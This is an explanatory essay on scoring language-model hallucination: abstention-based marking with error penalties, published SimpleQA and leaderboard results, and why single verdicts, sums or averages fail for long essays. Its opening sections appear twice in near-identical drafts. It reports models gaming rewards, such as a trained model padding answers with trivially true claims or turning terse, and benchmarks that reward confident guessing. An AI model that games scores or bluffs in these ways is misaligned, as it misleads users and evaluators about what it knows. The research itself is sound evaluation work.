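# Scoring hallucination in essays, unintelligible output and unanswerable prompts

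## How abstention-based scoring works and what it assumes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They produce fluent answers whether or not they have the facts, and some of those answers are false. Researchers call this hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. In its example, OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

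A model abstains when it declines to answer, typically by saying "I don't know". Abstention-based scoring awards a point for a correct answer, gives nothing or partial credit for an abstention, and takes points off for a wrong answer, so a model that abstains when it is unsure can outscore one that guesses. Examiners have long scored students this way. India's JEE entrance exam, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America and earlier versions of the SAT have all used some form of it, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint that argues for marking language models the same way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a reworked version published in *Nature* the following spring, added experiments to the mostly theoretical argument.

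Abstention-based scoring suits short factual questions. It works less well when the output is gibberish or an essay with dozens of claims, or when the question makes no sense or omits information the model needs.

Abstention-based scoring starts with three-way grading, which labels every response correct, incorrect or abstained. The grader is usually a judge, a second language model that compares the response with a reference answer. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024, is the standard test bed. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) includes a sample question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The reference answer is Michio Sugeno. A response that names Sugeno is correct, one that names someone else is incorrect, and one that names no one is an abstention.

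Outside such tidy cases, hallucination is hard to define. At the start of the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues cite Kees van Deemter's 2024 paper *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* and acknowledge that when a response contains several vague claims, it is unclear what to count. They avoid the problem by analysing an abstract set of errors, much as learning theorists study how a program tells photographs of dogs from photographs of cats without first deciding what to do with a photograph of both.

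### From the penalty to a threshold

Suppose a model has probability p of being right if it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, where L is the error penalty. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p)L

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model does best to answer when

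p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

and to abstain when p is lower. The value t is the confidence threshold. An examiner who starts from a threshold and wants the matching penalty uses L = t/(1 − t).

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The same 60% hunch is worth offering at a penalty of 1 and worth keeping back at a penalty of 3.

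The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues contains two slips. It gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, which is the value in the *Nature* article (a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds). It also describes the ideal model as one that abstains when its probability of being right is greater than the threshold, where they clearly mean less. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala correctly says that the model should answer "I don't know" when its confidence is below the threshold, and that the threshold can change with the context. He and his co-authors call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

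The same scheme can also be written in a reward form, which gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. The model's choice is the same, since a guess is worth p and an abstention is worth t. Kalai and colleagues use this form in most of their prompts because they find the incentive easier to grasp. If abstaining earns 75% credit, guessing is better than abstaining only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from a reward-form score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty-form score. This conversion keeps models in the same order but changes their scores, so 48 out of 100 in the reward form can be −5 in the penalty form.

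### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, is the special case L = 0. The threshold is then 0, so any guess that could be right is worth making. A model that has no idea when a person's birthday is has a 1 in 365 chance of being marked correct if it guesses "September 10" and no chance if it answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove the general result that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking, because whatever the model believes about the right answer, at least one response has some probability of being correct.

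In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge rate answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" could score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much the choice of score can matter. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues report SimpleQA percentages for GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, which were given no instruction about guessing. The last two columns below show the scores the penalty formula gives for these percentages, in points per hundred questions.

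| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 of a point per error puts GPT-5-mini ahead. At L = 1, a penalty of one point per error, both models score below zero, so a model that abstained on all 4,326 questions would beat them with a score of 0. GPT-5-mini's score is negative because it was right on only 43% of the questions it attempted, and a model needs 50% to break even at L = 1.

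In September 2025, OpenAI published a different set of figures for the same comparison, with 22% correct, 26% wrong and 52% unanswered for a model it lists as gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. The gap between the two sets shows how much an abstention rate can vary between published evaluations. At L = 1, the September figures give scores of −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini, which support the same conclusion as the other set.

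### Telling the model the rules

Deducting points for errors without telling the model beforehand changes its score but not its answers. The main proposal in both papers is therefore to put the marking scheme in the question. Kalai and colleagues call a question *open rubric* if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions will count. For L = 1, the added text explains that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For L = 0, it explains that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

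The paper argues for stating L, the penalty for a wrong answer, in the question because the right value is hard to choose. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could do a lot. OpenAI's specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't assign numbers. If a benchmark's designers keep the penalty hidden, a cautious model scores best at some values and a bold one at others, and developers can keep arguing about which value is fair. If the designers state the penalty in the question, even an arbitrary value is fair, and a single model can score best at every value.

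Results for the two small models support this. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of questions unanswered instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. So o4-mini's lead under plain accuracy came from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but gained only about 6 correct answers, roughly one in ten, which suggests that it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

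Kalai and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, in February 2026, on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the scores would give a developer reason to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. The technique was a consistency check, in which the model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the output is the first answer. If they don't, the output is "I don't know". The researchers ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under each condition and used GPT-4.1 to judge correctness. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

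| Model | No stated rule, L = 0 | No stated rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

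In the first column, the check lowers every model's accuracy. This is expected, because the check can only replace an answer with "I don't know", which scores zero. A developer who tracks accuracy will therefore leave the check out.

In the second column, the check raises all four models' scores even though nobody told them about penalties, so the gain comes only from subtracting errors. Stating the rule also raises the scores of the models without the check at L = 1, because they start to withhold weak guesses. Grok 4 gains the most, going from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9 points of accuracy when simply told to guess, so its original 0.37 understated what it could get right.

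I would put less weight on the third column than the article does.

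## How abstention-based scoring works and what it assumes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They produce fluent answers whether or not they have the facts. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. In its example, OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, all wrong.

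A model abstains when it declines to answer, typically with "I don't know". Abstention-based scoring awards a point for a correct answer, gives nothing (or partial credit) for an abstention, and deducts points for a wrong answer, so a model that abstains when it is unsure can outscore one that guesses. Examiners have long scored students this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, notes that India's JEE entrance exam, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America and earlier versions of the SAT have all used some form of it, and argues for marking language models the same way. A reworked version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following spring and added experiments to the mostly theoretical argument.

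The scheme suits short factual questions. It works less well when the output is gibberish or an essay with dozens of claims, or when the question makes no sense or omits information the model needs.

Abstention-based scoring starts with three-way grading, in which each response is marked correct, incorrect or abstained. The grader is usually a judge, meaning a second language model that compares the response with a reference answer. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, is commonly used as a test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) includes a sample question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, for which the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. A response that names Sugeno is correct, one that gives another name is incorrect, and one that gives no name is an abstention.

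Outside such clear-cut cases, hallucination is hard to define. Citing Kees van Deemter's 2024 paper *The pitfalls of defining hallucination*, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge at the start of the *Nature* article that a response may contain several vague claims, making it unclear what to count. They avoid the problem by analysing an abstract set of errors, much as learning theorists study how a program distinguishes photographs of dogs from photographs of cats without first deciding how to classify a photograph with both.

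### From the penalty to a threshold

Suppose a model has probability p of being right if it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, where L is the error penalty. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p)L

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model does best to answer when

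p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

and to abstain when p is lower. The value t is the confidence threshold. An examiner who starts from a threshold and wants the matching penalty uses L = t/(1 − t).

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The same 60% hunch is worth offering at a penalty of 1 and worth keeping back at a penalty of 3.

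The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues contains two errors. They give a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula and the *Nature* article both give 3 (a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds). They also write that the ideal model abstains when its probability of being right is *greater* than the target, but they plainly mean less. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala correctly says that the model should answer "I don't know" when its confidence is below the target, and that the target can change with the context. He and his co-authors call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

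The same scheme has a second form, which matters when reading published scores. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0. The model faces the same choice, since a guess is worth p and an abstention is worth t. Kalai and colleagues use this form in their main experiment because they find the incentive easier to grasp. If abstaining earns 75% credit, guessing is better only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. To convert a score from this reward form to the penalty form, subtract t and divide by 1 − t. The conversion preserves the order of two models but changes their scores. At t = 0.5, a score of 48 out of 100 in the reward form becomes −4 in the penalty form.

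### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It is the special case L = 0, where the threshold is also 0 and any guess that might be right is worth making. A model with no information about a person's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses "September 10" rather than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking, because whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one is above zero.

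Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for "I don't know". WildBench has a judge rate answers to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. But "I don't know" could score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Results for two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, show how much the choice of score can matter. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues report how both did on SimpleQA with no instruction about guessing. The last two columns below apply the penalty formula to the reported percentages, in points per hundred questions.

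| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |

GPT-5-mini is 4.6 points less accurate than o4-mini, but it gave less than a third as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 of a point per error therefore puts it ahead. At L = 1, both models score below zero, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would beat them with a score of 0. GPT-5-mini falls below zero because it was right on only 43% of the questions it attempted, and it needed 50% to break even.

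In September 2025, OpenAI published a different set of figures for the same comparison, with 22% correct, 26% wrong and 52% unanswered for a model it lists as gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. The gap between the two sets shows how much an abstention rate can vary from one published evaluation to the next. The models rank in the same order in both sets. At L = 1, the 2025 figures give scores of −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini.

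### Telling the model the rules

The main proposal in both papers is to put the marking scheme into the question, because deducting points afterwards without warning changes the marks but gives the test-taker no reason to answer differently. Kalai and colleagues call a question *open rubric* if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions will count. For L = 1, the added text might explain that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For L = 0, it explains that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

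Their case for stating the penalty, L, in the question is that L is hard to choose. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could do a lot. OpenAI's own specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't assign numbers. If a benchmark's designers keep the penalty hidden, a cautious model wins at some values and a bold one at others, and developers can dispute which value is fair. If the question states the penalty, answers can be marked objectively even when the value is arbitrary, and a single model can be the best at every value.

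An instruction to guess cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered from 63.2% to 1.5% and raised its accuracy to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. So o4-mini's lead under plain accuracy came from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and gained about 6 correct answers, a success rate of roughly one in ten, which suggests that it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

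In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran a larger experiment on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They tested whether the scores would give a developer reason to adopt a consistency check, a technique that reduces hallucination. The model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the output is the first answer. Otherwise, it is "I don't know". They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in each condition, and GPT-4.1 judged correctness. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

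| Model | No stated rule, L = 0 | No stated rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

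In the first column, the check lowers every model's accuracy because it can only replace an answer with "I don't know", which gets no credit. A developer who judges a model by its accuracy will therefore leave the check out.

In the second column, the check raises all four models' scores even though the prompts don't mention penalties, so the gain there comes only from subtracting errors. Stating the rule also raises the unaided models' scores at L = 1, most of all Grok 4's, from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 is 9 points more accurate when told to guess, so its original 0.37 understated how much it could get right.

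The third column deserves less weight than the article gives it. The instructions at L = 0 forbid abstaining, so the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points there are statistically significant, as is every difference in the table, but they come from a different technique than the one that lost accuracy in the first column. It is therefore a stretch to conclude that the same mitigation works better everywhere once the rubric is open.

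At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the stakes. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The researchers ran everything at default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table does not show which company's model is best.

Some evaluators already tell models the scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models, uses Google's 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, each question has carried a short note since 27 August 2026 saying that wrong answers carry no penalty and guesses are welcome. This is in effect an open rubric with L = 0. Without the note, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so the old accuracy scores mixed up what a model knew with how readily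 it answered. The note reduced the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. The score is now a cleaner measure of knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether a model can tell when to abstain.

### A leaderboard that subtracts errors

By contrast, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong guesses relative to abstentions so that the score reflects how useful a model would be in practice. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that is wrong as often as it is right. This corresponds to L = 1 and a threshold of 50%. On the leaderboard for the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial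 Analysis, 2025). The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two editions are not directly comparable.

Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy instead, with 68% correct. Its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong. As in the o4-mini comparison, the model with more correct answers also has more wrong ones, though the models here are much stronger.

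The same page also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis calculates by dividing the wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. For Claude Fable 5.1 that is roughly 22 out of 32, or 69%, even though the model was wrong on only about one question in five. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, rather than how often a user will get a false answer.

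### What the scheme takes for granted

All these calculations work because the questions meet certain criteria. According to Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* page, each SimpleQA question must have one indisputable answer that does not change over time and is supported by evidence. When questions don't meet these criteria, the scheme starts to rely on assumptions that may not hold.

Abstention-based scoring needs a single verdict for each response, and its formulas grade correctness as either 0 or 1. Kalai and colleagues list this as a limit in their preprint, since hallucinations often arise in open-ended tasks such as writing a biography. Their framework can count such a text as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, but they grant that degrees of hallucination would be more natural.

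The judge also has to recognise abstentions. "I don't know" is easy to classify, but a response that hedges, omits the doubtful detail or asks the user a question also signals uncertainty and does not clearly fit any of the three categories. Both papers acknowledge this. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues call the categories "deliberately simple" and would like evaluations adapted to phrases such as "I would guess".

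Abstention-based scoring also assumes that the text is intelligible. A hallucination is by definition plausible, and the theory in both papers covers only plausible strings. Kalai and colleagues list nonsense among the preprint's limits, but note that leading models rarely produce it and that their main theorem still holds if the definitions are changed to include it. The *Nature* article keeps that last point in its Methods. Neither paper proposes a score for nonsense.

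Abstention-based scoring also assumes that the prompt and response are enough to determine whether the answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues call information missing from both "latent context", as when a user asks about phones and means land lines, and they exclude such cases from their definition of an error. The *Nature* article drops this from its discussion of limits, which is odd because it opens with a related case. Three chatbots were asked what PGGB stands for, and each invented a different answer, one of which was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". According to the article, a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for more context, but three-way grading has no separate category for asking for context.

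Finally, every error receives the same penalty L, whether a date is off by a day or a century. Kalai and colleagues concede in the preprint that their categories ignore the size of an error, but defend this "false trichotomy" as better than a false dichotomy because it at least leaves room for "I don't know". In *Nature* they suggest that tests with unstated, context-specific penalties could measure whether a model can judge how serious a mistake is without being told. Someone would still have to assign a number to each kind of harm, which they acknowledge is hard.

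## Why one verdict for a whole essay fails

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that counting a whole biography as an error because of one falsehood is less natural than grading by degrees. The difference matters because, under the strict rule, each sentence a model adds is another chance for the whole biography to fail.

Suppose a model writes a biography with 40 claims, a claim being a short statement that someone could check on its own. Each claim is 98% likely to be true, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole biography is free of errors is then

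0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.446

or about 45%. At an error penalty of L = 3, the expected score is 0.446 − 0.554 × 3, or about −1.2. "I don't know" scores 0, so the model does better to write nothing, even though its biography would on average contain 39 true claims and one false one.

A penalty of 3 sets the confidence threshold at 75%, so the text is worth submitting only if the chance that it has no errors is above 75%. That chance is 75.4% after 14 claims and 73.9% after 15, so the model should stop after 14. The table gives the maximum number of claims for other levels of reliability.

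| Chance that each claim is true | Most claims worth writing at L = 1 | At L = 3 | At L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 98% | 34 | 14 | 5 |
| 99% | 68 | 28 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 57 | 21 |

The rule is worse than even these limits suggest. At L = 3, the expected score falls from 0.92 for one claim to 0.01 for fourteen, so a model that can choose its own length should write only one sentence.

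The rule also gives the same mark to a biography with one wrong date and one with twenty inventions. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, argue that abstaining from a whole long text is too restrictive, because a typical failure is one overconfident detail in an otherwise reasonable answer. They cite the 2023 demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard, which claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Such pictures had existed for nearly two decades, and removing two words would have fixed the claim. But the example also supports strict marking, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value after the mistake, even though the sentences around it were true.

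### When errors are not independent

Real errors may cluster in the same texts, which would make error-free texts more common than calculated. In the extreme case, where every biography is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 98% would have no errors, and writing one would score much better than declining to write.

Errors within a text seem to cluster only weakly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and used an automatic checker to label each claim as supported or not. The correlation between errors in neighbouring claims was about 0.1, and close to zero for claims further apart. If each claim in the 40-claim example is correlated that weakly with the one before it, the chance of an error-free biography rises from 45% to 48%, and the expected score at L = 3 is still about −1.1.

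Zhao and colleagues also falsified the opening sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. Accuracy in the first sentence fell from 97% to 83%, but it stayed at about 91% in the rest of the text, so one early falsehood did not lead to a string of others.

Differences between subjects can matter much more, but this correlation misses them because it compares each claim with the average error rate of its own biography. Suppose half the biographies are of famous people, with claims that are 99.9% reliable, and half are of obscure people, with claims that are 96.1% reliable. The average is still 98%, but 58% of the biographies are free of errors. At L = 3, biographies of famous people have an expected score of 0.84 and those of obscure people −2.2. A model that can tell the two apart should write about the famous people and decline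 the rest, which is sensible behaviour. A single verdict can therefore teach a model which subjects to avoid, but it does a poor job of teaching it which sentences to leave out.

However, accuracy falls as a text gets longer. Zhao and colleagues found that 94.5% of claims were supported when they asked for about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. They attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably, since accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. If claims come at a steady rate per word, only about 90% of those in the second hundred words were supported. A fixed 98% therefore overstates the accuracy of the later parts of a long text.

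In the experiment with the altered openings, the unaltered biographies had about 60 claims after the first sentence, and 91% of those claims were supported. If errors were independent, only about one such biography in 350 would have none. The experiment used a GPT-4o version from August 2024, so that model's error rate is a poor guide to current models. But even at 99% accuracy per claim, a 60-claim biography is more than twice as long as the rule allows at L = 3.

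### Why an all-or-nothing reward can work in training

There is good evidence that a single verdict can work. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to a prompt and training shifts it towards those with higher rewards. A response earned 1 if a second model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. After training, the average biography had 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped about 16 wrong claims per biography and almost no correct ones, although the reward never identified which claims were wrong.

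The calculation above suggests that this model should have stopped writing. "I don't know" also earned the full reward of 1, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 100%, so abstaining could never score lower than answering. The model kept writing because the training objective also penalised it for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model exploited the reward by producing very short, uninformative responses.

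A benchmark has no original model to compare a response with, so it can't use this safeguard. An all-or-nothing score would also hide most of the improvement. The average biography had about 21 wrong claims before training and 5 afterwards, but most biographies would presumably fail both times.

### Adding up or averaging the claims

An essay can instead be scored claim by claim, with 1 point for each true claim and −L for each false one. Adding up the points rewards length, because any claim whose probability of being true is above the threshold raises the expected total, however trivial it is. Dividing the total by the number of claims removes that incentive but rewards brevity, since the safest text is a single sentence that nobody could dispute.

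The table below compares the expected scores of four responses at L = 3. The first is the 40-claim biography above. The second adds twenty trivial statements that are certain to be true.

| Response | One verdict | Sum over claims | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 useful claims, each 98% likely to be true | −1.2 | 36.8 | 0.92 |
| The same 40 claims plus 20 certain trivialities | −1.2 | 56.8 | 0.95 |
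| One certain triviality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | undefined |

None of the three methods ranks the plain biography first. The sum ranks the padded version highest, while the other two rank the single trivial claim highest. The average is also undefined for a response with no claims, so the evaluator has to set a score for abstaining by convention.

The most common average is precision, the share of a text's claims that evidence supports. *Core* (2024), a paper on making this measure harder to cheat, gives the example of a model that is asked for a biography of Joe Biden, repeats "Biden is a human." ten times and gets a perfect score. An evaluator can delete repeated claims fairly easily, but distinct claims that are true, vague and useless are harder to handle because someone has to decide what counts as informative.

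Models can learn to exploit averages. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the share of supported claims. Across two sets of long-form prompts, the share of wrong claims fell from 62% to 41%. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares responses to general requests, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, compared with 53.9% under the all-or-nothing reward. The model gamed the reward by adding true but irrelevant information and by replacing details with broad statements that were trivially true. Training gives a model thousands of chances to find such loopholes, so a model that wasn't trained on the score may not exploit it at all. But a developer who selects models by their precision will still tend to favour the ones that write less.

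Averaging can also make a serious error look minor. At L = 3, one false claim among 40 lowers the average from 1 to 0.9, whether the error is a misspelt village name or a wrong drug dose.

### An omitted claim leaves no trace

Neither the sum nor the average accounts for abstention inside a text. An evaluator can count the blanks on a short test because each question requires an answer, but a biography has no set list of facts to include. If it omits a birth date, the evaluator can't tell from the text whether the reason was uncertainty about the date, a judgment that it was unimportant, or a lack of space.

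In the biography study by Chen and colleagues, we know that the trained model left out about 16 wrong claims only because we can compare its new biographies with its earlier ones. An evaluator with only the new biographies would see 13.6 claims on average and couldn't tell that any had been left out. To count abstentions claim by claim, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain.

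A model can make an omission visible by writing "I could not establish her date of birth", but giving credit for such statements lets it inflate its score. In the reward form, an abstention earns t points. At t = 0.75, a model could add a hundred true statements that it doesn't know some detail, such as the subject's shoe size, and collect 75 points. On a short test, the reward and penalty forms rank models in the same order because every model faces the same number of questions. In an essay, the model decides how many items there are, so the two forms can rank the same essays differently.

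### Grading the whole response from 1 to 10

Another approach avoids counting claims by having a judge rate the quality of the whole text. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots. One user wants a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit and the global economy, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. For each task, GPT-4-Turbo acts as the judge and gets a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether the essay is long enough and has the historical references. It then describes the response's strengths and weaknesses and gives a score from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each score and double the result, so that a barely acceptable response counts as 0.

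| Score | Description in the rubric | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Very poor, makes no sense | −8 to −6 |
| 3–4 | Poor, does not help the user in a meaningful way | −4 to −2 |
| 5–6 | Fair, but with issues such as factual errors, hallucinations or missing key information | 0 to 2 |
| 7–8 | Good, but could be better | 4 to 6 |
| 9–10 | Perfect | 8 to 10 |

Kalai and colleagues object that "I don't know" may score in the 3–4 band, below a helpful answer with hallucinations. If so, the rubric encourages bluffing even more than plain accuracy does. Under plain accuracy, a guess that is certain to be wrong ties with "I don't know". Under this rubric, the guess would score about two points higher before rescaling, so a model would never gain by abstaining, however unsure it was. A wholly invented answer might also drop to 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, but it would then only tie with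 "I don't know". The objection is based on the rubric's wording, not on scores that the judge gave to actual abstentions.

In the rubric's defence, most of these users want something made. Someone who asks for a program to delete certain images from a folder gets nothing from "I don't know", whereas a draft with one mistake may need only a small correction. An honest model would also usually answer the G20 request by writing the essay without the figures it was unsure of, and such an essay could score well under the rubric. The ratings also agree with human preferences. For the six strongest models in the comparison, Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between WildBench scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses.

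That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because voters may not check facts and a judge can overlook errors. In one example from Chen and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised a judge's rating of overall quality by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. When they used such ratings as the training reward, the share of wrong claims in long responses rose from 62% to 65%. Their judge did not use WildBench's checklists, so the result may not fully apply to WildBench.

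I think the WildBench rubric is a fair measure of usefulness when users can spot and fix mistakes, but a bad one when they will act on the answer without checking it. It measures hallucination poorly because its 5–6 band covers both invented facts and missing ones. An essay that leaves out doubtful figures and one that includes made-up figures can both score a 5, so the score cannot show how often a model hallucinates.

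## Splitting a text into claims and checking each one

To find out how many facts a model invented in an essay, an evaluator has to check them one at a time. The usual method breaks the essay into claims, looks for evidence on each one and reports the essay's precision. Take this short paragraph about Mary I of England, which contains an opinion, a wrong date and an invented detail:

> Mary I was born in Greenwich in 1516, the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon. She became queen in July 1553 and married Philip of Spain the following year. She was a tragic figure. As a child, she kept a tame fox at Ludlow. She died in 1557.

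The full procedure has six steps.

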